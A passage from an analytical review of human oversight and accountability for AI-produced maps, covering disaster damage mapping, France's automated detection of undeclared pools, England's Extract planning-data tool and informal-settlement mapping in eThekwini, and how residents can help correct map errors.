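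The review covered only records in English and searched for reports from a selected group of international organisations, so it could easily have missed work by national and local emergency agencies. Its percentages describe what this literature reports, not how common oversight is in practice.

### Who answers for a wrong map

Testing a review process does not settle whom the reviewers answer to. Gevaert, Carman and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and accountability of AI in disaster risk management*, argue that AI can weaken accountability because the people who build a model are often far from the disaster and unfamiliar with the place. Under the definition of accountability they adopt, those responsible must explain and justify their conduct, others can question and judge it, and the judgement can have consequences. The inspection in Florida guarded against errors, but by this definition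 it did not make anyone accountable to the residents whose houses were on the map.

Distance also affects what people notice. Gevaert and colleagues cite research in which residents of informal settlements examined drone images of their own areas. The objects they considered sensitive varied greatly between places, and a remote analyst could easily overlook such differences. Gevaert and colleagues also warn that officials may trust an algorithm's prediction over a victim's own account, which wrongs the victim by dismissing their knowledge of what happened. For example, a family might report a flooded ground floor and be refused help because the map shows their house as undamaged.

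Hype can also lead agencies to use immature tools in dangerous situations. Gevaert and colleagues give a promising example of how to prevent this. In a Red Cross and Red Crescent programme that releases money before a predicted disaster, a committee checks whether the proposed AI model is valid and whether a simpler system based on expert judgement would work better. Unlike a reviewer who checks individual labels, such a committee can reject the whole model.

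The article is a call for research, supported by examples rather than measurements. It does not show how often remote development causes errors, or that involving residents reduces them. Residents can also be mistaken or disagree with each other. But people can be owed an explanation even when the map is right, so the argument about accountability does not depend on residents being better at spotting damage.

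Later work has answered only part of this argument. Manzini and colleagues cite the article when discussing AI's unequal effects, which they give as one reason to keep human oversight. In their work, a team with technical knowledge and disaster experience provided that oversight. They did not examine whether social bias affects managers' choices about where to fly drones, although a neighbourhood that no drone photographs gets no damage map for anyone to check.

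HASTE also reduces the distance by letting responders' own analysts train a model without writing code. A local analyst may know things about the area that a distant developer does not. Still, the tool does not by itself give residents a way to challenge a label. Jose and colleagues found that 20 of their 74 records used local or secondary data, but only eight described affected communities taking part or helping with design. Like Gevaert and colleagues, they distinguish using data about people from being accountable to them.

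The response to two earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026 shows how emergency mapping can include residents' knowledge. *When Nothing Was Clear, Venezuelans Built a Shared Map of the Damage* (Cox, 2026), an article published by Esri, describes how residents reported collapsed buildings and missing relatives online while cloud blocked the satellites. Mapping specialists added the reports to a shared map. On the fourth day, they began showing residents' figures above the confirmed official ones on the same dashboard, so anyone could see where they differed.

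Microsoft's lab mapped part of the same coast from satellite images and flagged 8,400 buildings as damaged. It kept conflicting results from overlapping images so that people could review them later. Residents' reports could be used in the same way, as evidence the model did not have. If a resident reported a collapsed building that the satellite map showed as intact, accountability as Gevaert and colleagues use the term would require a named official to have someone check the building, explain the label to the resident, and correct the map if it was wrong.

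## Stated and actual oversight in planning and land use

A planning authority usually has weeks or months to look up a permit, write to an owner or visit a site. These checks help only if someone does them before the map affects other work.

Maps often affect a plan long before anyone makes a formal decision. Suppose a city maps its informal settlements in January, uses the map in March to estimate the cost of water pipes, and asks councillors to approve the budget in September. If the map misses a settlement, the budget will not include pipes for it. Councillors then never decide whether to fund those pipes, and someone who reviews only the September decision will not notice the omission.

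Harm can also appear years later. If an officer approves a conservation boundary that is 50 metres out of place, a homeowner may discover the error only when the council refuses an extension. By then the officer may have left and may never learn from the mistake. A planning office therefore has to keep the source of each record for as long as the record is in force.

### Undeclared pools in France

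The DGFiP, France's tax authority, uses a system called Foncier innovant to find pools and buildings that owners have not declared for property tax. A 2025 report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes how it works. Aircraft photograph the whole country every three years at 25 cm per pixel. Software outlines possible pools and compares them with owners' declarations, and a tax officer checks every mismatch by hand. In *Foncier innovant*, a 2022 press document, the DGFiP promised this check and said that owners would have a chance to declare a pool before being taxed on it.

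According to the DGFiP, more than 60% of the automatic detections that officers review are false alarms, such as farm tarpaulins or solar panels mistaken for pools. The software can also assign a pool to a neighbour whose house is closer to it. The authority deliberately chose a setting that produces many false alarms, because a stricter one would have missed more undeclared pools and so treated taxpayers unequally.

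That choice is reasonable if officers reliably remove the false alarms. Suppose 1,000 detections include 600 false alarms and 400 undeclared pools, and officers recognise all the real ones. If they wrongly accept 5% of the false alarms, 30 of the 430 letters (7%) go to people who owe nothing. If they accept 20%, 120 of the 520 letters (23%) do.

The published figures are hard to reconcile and do not show which of these is closer to the truth. In *Using and harnessing artificial intelligence in the cadastre*, Guegan (2024) reported that officers received 208,800 detected pools in 2022 and validated 148,700 as taxable. They therefore rejected about 29%, less than half the share that the DGFiP gave parliament. If the 148,700 pools were 40% of all detections, the total would have been about 372,000. The two figures may describe different stages of the process, so an auditor should ask for the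 count at each stage. Neither measures how often officers accept a false alarm or how many pools the software misses.

Officers also cannot settle every case from a photograph. A pool is taxable if it is fixed to the ground and nobody could move it without demolishing it, which an aerial image may not show. The Assembly's rapporteurs found that officers often have to discuss the facts with the owner. These discussions probably take far longer than looking at images. At 20 seconds each, checking all 208,800 detections would take 1,160 hours. If only one in ten of the validated pools led to a half-hour discussion, the discussions would take about 7,400 hours.

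Much of the work therefore falls on tax staff and owners. The rapporteurs note that the DGFiP's land surveyors took on new checking tasks when their numbers were already low. The authority's surveyor workforce fell from the equivalent of 1,156 full-time staff in 2015 to 816 in 2025. This left fewer people to do the checking, but most of the decline came before the system, so the software did not cause it. The DGFiP says it has since increased recruitment. In one department, Puy-de-Dôme, property tax teams were reluctant at first but later said the tool saved them time.

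Unions told the rapporteurs that the software plots buildings imprecisely on the cadastral plan, the official map of land parcels, and that surveyors who mostly check screens will lose the expertise they bring to local tax commissions. A member of the Assemblée nationale also called the pilot unconvincing and objected that a subcontractor in Madagascar did the bulk processing. These criticisms don't measure error, but an auditor asking who checks what should include the work they describe.

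In 2023, the Court of Auditors criticised the authority for not extending the searches to Corsica and the overseas territories, which it considered unequal treatment. But the rapporteurs found that the searches had reached Corsica that year. In the overseas territories, the DGFiP was waiting for recent photographs and training the software not to mistake blue roofs for pools. An earlier launch there would have covered more taxpayers but also given local officers more false alarms to remove.

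The system is now expanding to other buildings and to the cadastral plan, which will show buildings as they look from above instead of as surveyors measured them on the ground. Boursorama's *Impôts : après les piscines, le fisc s'attaque aux abris de jardin* (2026) reports that owners of garden sheds and verandas may soon receive letters, and that sheds of 10 to 15 m² are of particular interest. Small errors matter for buildings of this size. At 25 cm per pixel, an outline one pixel too long and one pixel too wide would give a shed three metres square an area of 10.6 m² instead of 9 m². An officer looking at the same photograph could easily miss this error, which the owner could show by measuring the shed.

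France Urbaine, an association of large cities, argues that the results should be compared with what the same budget would have achieved through physical inspections. That comparison should include the number of wrong letters as well as the revenue. The rapporteurs consider it too early to judge and want the government to give parliament a full assessment.

### Digitised planning records in England

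England's planning ministry, MHCLG, offers councils a tool called Extract that turns scanned planning documents into digital maps. It handles conservation areas, tree preservation orders and "Article 4 directions", which require owners to apply for permission to make changes they could otherwise make without it. According to MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026), the tool became available to every planning authority in June, and 50 were soon using it.

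The ministry says users review everything Extract produces before exporting it. MHCLG Digital's *Extract unlocking England's planning data* (2026) adds that officers confirm that the data is accurate, after which others can rely on it for decisions.

*Extract evaluation*, by the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which helped to build the tool, explains why this review is necessary, describing Extract as "not suitable to be an automated solution". The team compared Extract's drafts with existing digital records for 413 documents and ran the documents through the tool three times to see whether the results changed.

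| Document | Expected share of drafts with a good map | Good in all three runs | Poor in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation area | 81–89% | 79% | 12% |
| Tree preservation order | 58–72% | 56% | 26% |
| Article 4 direction | 40–58% | 39% | 42% |

A "good" draft still needs correction. For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, the area shared by the draft and existing shapes must be at least 80% of the total area they cover together. A square conservation area 500 metres wide could be drawn 55 metres out of place and still pass. For a tree preservation order, four in five trees must be within 10 metres of their correct positions, but a tree plotted 10 metres away could appear in a neighbour's garden.

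These figures describe the drafts. The evaluation does not report how accurate the records are after officers review them, which is what a homeowner or planning inspector needs to know. The effect of the review is therefore unknown, even if every officer checks carefully.

Human oversight can also miss some outdated information, because officers compare the draft with the original document. The evaluation found a few cases where that document listed trees that had since been felled or zones that the council had since removed from the order. Extract had copied the document accurately, so an officer with only the scan would have approved an outdated record. The existing digital records are imperfect too. For tree preservation orders, they contained the correct date in 66% of cases, compared with 93% for Extract.

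The ministry's headline claim is that Extract can do up to two hours' work in two minutes for some documents. Two minutes is the average time to produce a draft and doesn't include review. Officers then needed 5 to 20 minutes to correct a good draft, and the team had no data on how long it takes to correct a bad one. The team estimates that councils will save about half their time overall, but has low confidence in this figure because few users took part.

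A council could use some of the time saved to check whether the review works. According to the evaluation, Extract should reduce the work for an authority with 600 documents from 515 hours to 260. A second officer could digitise 60 of the reviewed documents from scratch, without seeing the finished records, and then compare the two versions. At 40 minutes each, this would take 40 hours, less than a sixth of the time saved. If the comparison found no serious errors, the council would have an estimate of the serious error rate, though the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

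Mistakes in these records can spread to later AI tools, which the ministry wants the records to support. One such tool is Augmented Planning Decisions, a prototype for assessing householder applications, such as those for extensions. *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026), a government press release, says that trials began in May under an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty, and that a national rollout could follow from 2027. Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils are testing the prototype, which is meant to halve processing times.

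MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) says that a human planning officer "will always be involved in the decision-making process". That could mean an officer who studies the drawings and visits the street, or one who edits a finished draft. The difference matters under the UK's rules on automated decisions and for accuracy. If Extract wrongly puts a house outside a conservation area and an officer approves that boundary, the assessment tool may later report to a different officer that no restriction applies. The second officer would have little reason to open the old scan. Before the rollout, the ministry could give officers practice applications with misplaced boundaries and count how many they notice.

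### Maps of informal settlements in eThekwini

In France and England, the people on the map are mostly property owners with an address and an official file. Residents of informal settlements often have neither, so a city may depend much more on images to know they are there. Tonnarelli and Mora, in *Responsible AI for Cities*, studied how the South African municipality of eThekwini introduced BEAM, the building mapper mentioned earlier. They interviewed 13 managers and technical staff from the municipality and UNITAC, the UN technology programme that built the tool, but no residents.

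The municipality's Human Settlement Unit asked for the maps because marking buildings by hand took too long. The unit plans services for about 314,000 households in 580 settlements, many of which face growing flood risks. Responsibility later moved to the central mapping department, which wanted building outlines for the entire city. Nobody retrained the model for this, and it performed poorly on the larger buildings in formal neighbourhoods and industrial areas.

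BEAM was 94% accurate on images from 2019 but significantly worse on those from 2020 because the light, season and camera had changed, so the model needed retraining. It also sometimes mistook buses or roadside shadows for buildings. Staff needed a way to retrain it without programming, and they were more interested in how far they could trust a result than in how the algorithm worked. The advertised 72-hour processing time was based on using a powerful computer, which the municipality had to buy. With power cuts and normal working hours, one official expected the job to take three or four weeks.

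Several officials thought the maps were good enough for citywide estimates. One considered an error of 1% acceptable because staff would examine a settlement more closely once they had selected it for a project. This works for settlements that are on the map. But 1% of 314,000 households is about 3,100, or nearly six settlements of average size. If the errors were concentrated in a few places, staff might never examine those places more closely.

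Residents had almost no influence on the tool. Most interviewees saw no need to involve them, and one manager said, "We didn't feel that it was particularly useful to bring community members in." The manager reasoned that BEAM only did an existing job faster and more cheaply. Residents know which structures are homes and which settlements the map has missed, though they would gain little from a workshop on image segmentation. Another official argued that communities should know about the margin of error because the city makes decisions from the data.

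The municipality also connected with residents through public presentations and by inviting an organisation experienced in community-based mapping to join the project's reference group. Tonnarelli and Mora do not report that residents changed the maps through either route.

UNITAC staff worried that officials could use even a correct map to find and evict people occupying land illegally. One interviewee said that an agreement between UN-Habitat and the municipality allows the data to be used only for planning, and South African law also restricts evictions. However, residents who do not know about the map cannot easily tell whether the city is keeping to the agreement. Tonnarelli and Mora recommend explaining the technology's possible consequences to communities rather than the model's inner workings.

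The interviews took place in 2023, before the tool was fully operational, so they show how officials planned to use the maps but not what happened to any settlement.

### What research on planning tools reports

eThekwini was not unusual in giving residents so little influence over a model. *Evolving from Rules to Learning in Urban Modeling and Planning Support Systems* (2025) reviewed 1,290 publications from 2000 to 2025 on urban models and on planning support systems, the software that planners use to compare options. Work on transparency, fairness and accountability has grown quickly since 2018, but it remains the smallest of the four areas in the review, and projects apply these ideas unevenly.

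Many projects invite residents and other interested groups to comment during the initial design, but leave little room for changes once the model is in use. This timing is a problem because people could notice most of the errors described above only after seeing an actual map. Few studies measure whether transparency or participation affects planning outcomes in the long run, and most research on fairness and inclusion comes from technologically advanced regions.

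The review proposes four minimum practices:

- explain the model in terms that non-specialists understand;
- report separately the uncertainty that comes from the data, from the model and from assumptions about the future;
- document where the data came from and which version of the model produced each result;
- let participants' comments change the model's design.

Separating the kinds of uncertainty is especially useful in planning because each has a different remedy. If a map of future housing is doubtful because the photographs are old, the city can buy new ones. If the doubt comes from not knowing how many people will move there, the city needs a plan that works for several population sizes.

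The review reports that tools with these practices gain more lasting trust and adoption. This is an interpretation of the literature rather than an experimental result, and better-funded projects may be more likely both to follow these practices and to gain trust and adoption. A language model first screened the publications, and two people who checked samples of its choices agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review excluded reports from outside academic publishing, so it may have missed good practice that councils describe only in their own documents.

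### What residents need in order to correct a map

Residents can supply evidence that neither the model nor the officer has, but only if the authority makes several things possible.

| What residents need | What the authority provides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter or local announcement before it acts | People missing from the records receive no letter |
| Access | The image, its date, the model's outline and the official record | Residents see only a finished map |
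| Correction | A simple form and a deadline for checking the claim | The office corrects one copy and other systems keep the error |
| Objection | A way to dispute how it uses the map | Staff accept comments only about factual errors |
| Appeal | Someone independent who can change the result | The appeal body can only confirm that staff followed procedure |

*Notice* has to reach people early enough for them to respond. The French letters do this fairly well, since owners can reply before they receive a tax bill. A deputy, Bastien Lachaud, has challenged the government over another property tax process, in which he says automated updates go ahead without prior checks. He asked whether the government would suspend the process until all affected taxpayers had received full information. His question doesn't prove there is a fault, and the process may not involve aerial images, but it shows why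 an authority should publish when its notices go out and what they contain. For tools that affect a whole city, a public register can also help. Tonnarelli and Mora mention that Amsterdam and Helsinki have registers of the algorithms used in their services.

People should have *access* to everything they need to test the claim. French property owners can look up the aerial photographs on a public website, but to dispute a detection they also need to see which object the software outlined and which parcel it assigned to them.

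A correction has to reach every copy of the record. Councils export Extract's results to their own systems and to a national platform, so a boundary that an officer fixes in one place could remain wrong in another. Each record should have an identifier that links the copies, and the resident should receive confirmation once they all match.

A person can raise an *objection* to a map while accepting that it is accurate. For example, a resident of eThekwini might agree that a building is in the right place but object to the city's using the map for evictions. The resident could not record that objection on a form whose only question is "Is this building correct?"

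The appeal should go to someone who did not approve the original result, can see the evidence and has the power to reverse the decision. People do use such routes when they have a strong reason. According to an Assemblée nationale committee record, between 2017 and 2022 France cancelled an average of more than €500 million a year in property tax bills sent to the wrong owner, affecting 444,000 taxpayers. The authority usually corrects these bills after the recipient complains. These were general property tax errors, not errors by AI, and the total excludes anyone who paid without noticing the mistake.

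Even a good process finds some errors more readily than others. An owner who receives a letter about a pool that doesn't exist has good reason to reply, but someone whose real pool the software missed has a reason to keep quiet. In eThekwini, by contrast, a family missing from the map may lose access to services and would want to report the error, but the city cannot write to a household it does not know about. Authorities therefore need random site visits to find missed pools, and local announcements or community organisations to reach missing households.

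### Whether consultation counts as oversight

Planning authorities commonly consult the public before adopting a plan. An ordinary consultation on a land-use plan rarely provides human oversight in Gaube and colleagues' sense, which requires people who are assigned to monitor a system and able to intervene, though a supplier might present it as oversight. The authority usually asks residents whether they like the proposals, not whether the map they are based on is right. Residents have no duty to check anything, and the authority may be free to reject what they say.

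A consultation can become part of oversight if the authority publishes the map and its sources, asks residents specifically about errors, and assigns an officer to check each report and correct the map before the vote. The officer remains responsible. Residents are unpaid and untrained, so the authority cannot reasonably blame them for an error that nobody reported.

Automating the analysis of consultation responses can make it harder for residents to get map errors corrected. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes pilots in which English planning authorities used AI to analyse responses to local plan consultations. This could free officers to investigate what people say. But if a resident writes that the map shows a private yard as a public road, the software might file the comment under "transport" with hundreds of complaints about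 traffic, and the officer who maintains the map would never see it. A separate form for map errors, with a pin for the location, would avoid the problem. An authority could also read a random sample of responses in full and count the factual corrections that the software's summary left out.

A council can measure whether residents catch errors. Suppose officers visit a random sample of parcels during the consultation and find 20 wrong labels. They then check the comments and find that residents had reported five of these and the council had corrected three. The consultation process has therefore corrected 15% of the known errors.

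With a result like that, the council could call the consultation a useful source of evidence, but not a safeguard that makes the map reliable. Without comparing the comments with site visits, it would have no basis for either statement.

### Objections to relying on residents

The most common objection to participation is that a full consultation can take months, during which people may be waiting for homes or water pipes. The authority could limit the delay by writing only to people whose rights or services would change, setting a fixed period for replies, and letting undisputed parts of the plan go ahead. Checking with residents early can also save time later, because moving a line on a draft map is much easier than reopening an adopted plan or moving a pipe. Where delay would cause serious harm, such as in a settlement without clean water, the authority can start with work it can reverse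 and correct the map as residents respond.

Residents also have interests that can affect what they report. An owner may deny having a pool to avoid tax, and a neighbour may report a shed out of spite. An officer should treat such statements as evidence and test them against a photograph, a permit or a visit. These interests are not a reason to exclude residents from checking maps, since officials also have interests, including revenue and deadlines, and still check them.

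The objection that participants are unrepresentative is harder to answer. People with free time, secure housing and confidence in dealing with officials are more likely to respond. This matters less for factual corrections than critics suggest, because one person with a tape measure can show that a shed is 9 m² regardless of who else takes part. But it matters a great deal for questions of value, such as whether the city should use aerial images to look for illegal buildings at all, because the most vocal respondents may not reflect what residents want. A randomly selected panel, with payment and interpreters, would represent residents better, though it can also miss people who are absent from official lists.

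Unequal participation can also make a map less fair, even if every correction is right. Suppose two districts each have 100 wrong labels, and residents of the wealthier one report 40 while residents of the poorer one report five. Once those are corrected, 60 errors remain in the wealthier district and 95 in the poorer one. The map is more accurate in both districts than before, but the poorer one now has 35 more errors than the wealthier one.

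The authority can reduce this gap without ignoring the 40 valid reports. It can track reports by district and send officers to make random checks where few people respond. In informal settlements, it could pay community organisations to walk the streets with a printed map, mark missing homes and explain what the city intends to do with the results. Those surveys would also show whether few residents respond because the map is accurate or because they don't know it exists.
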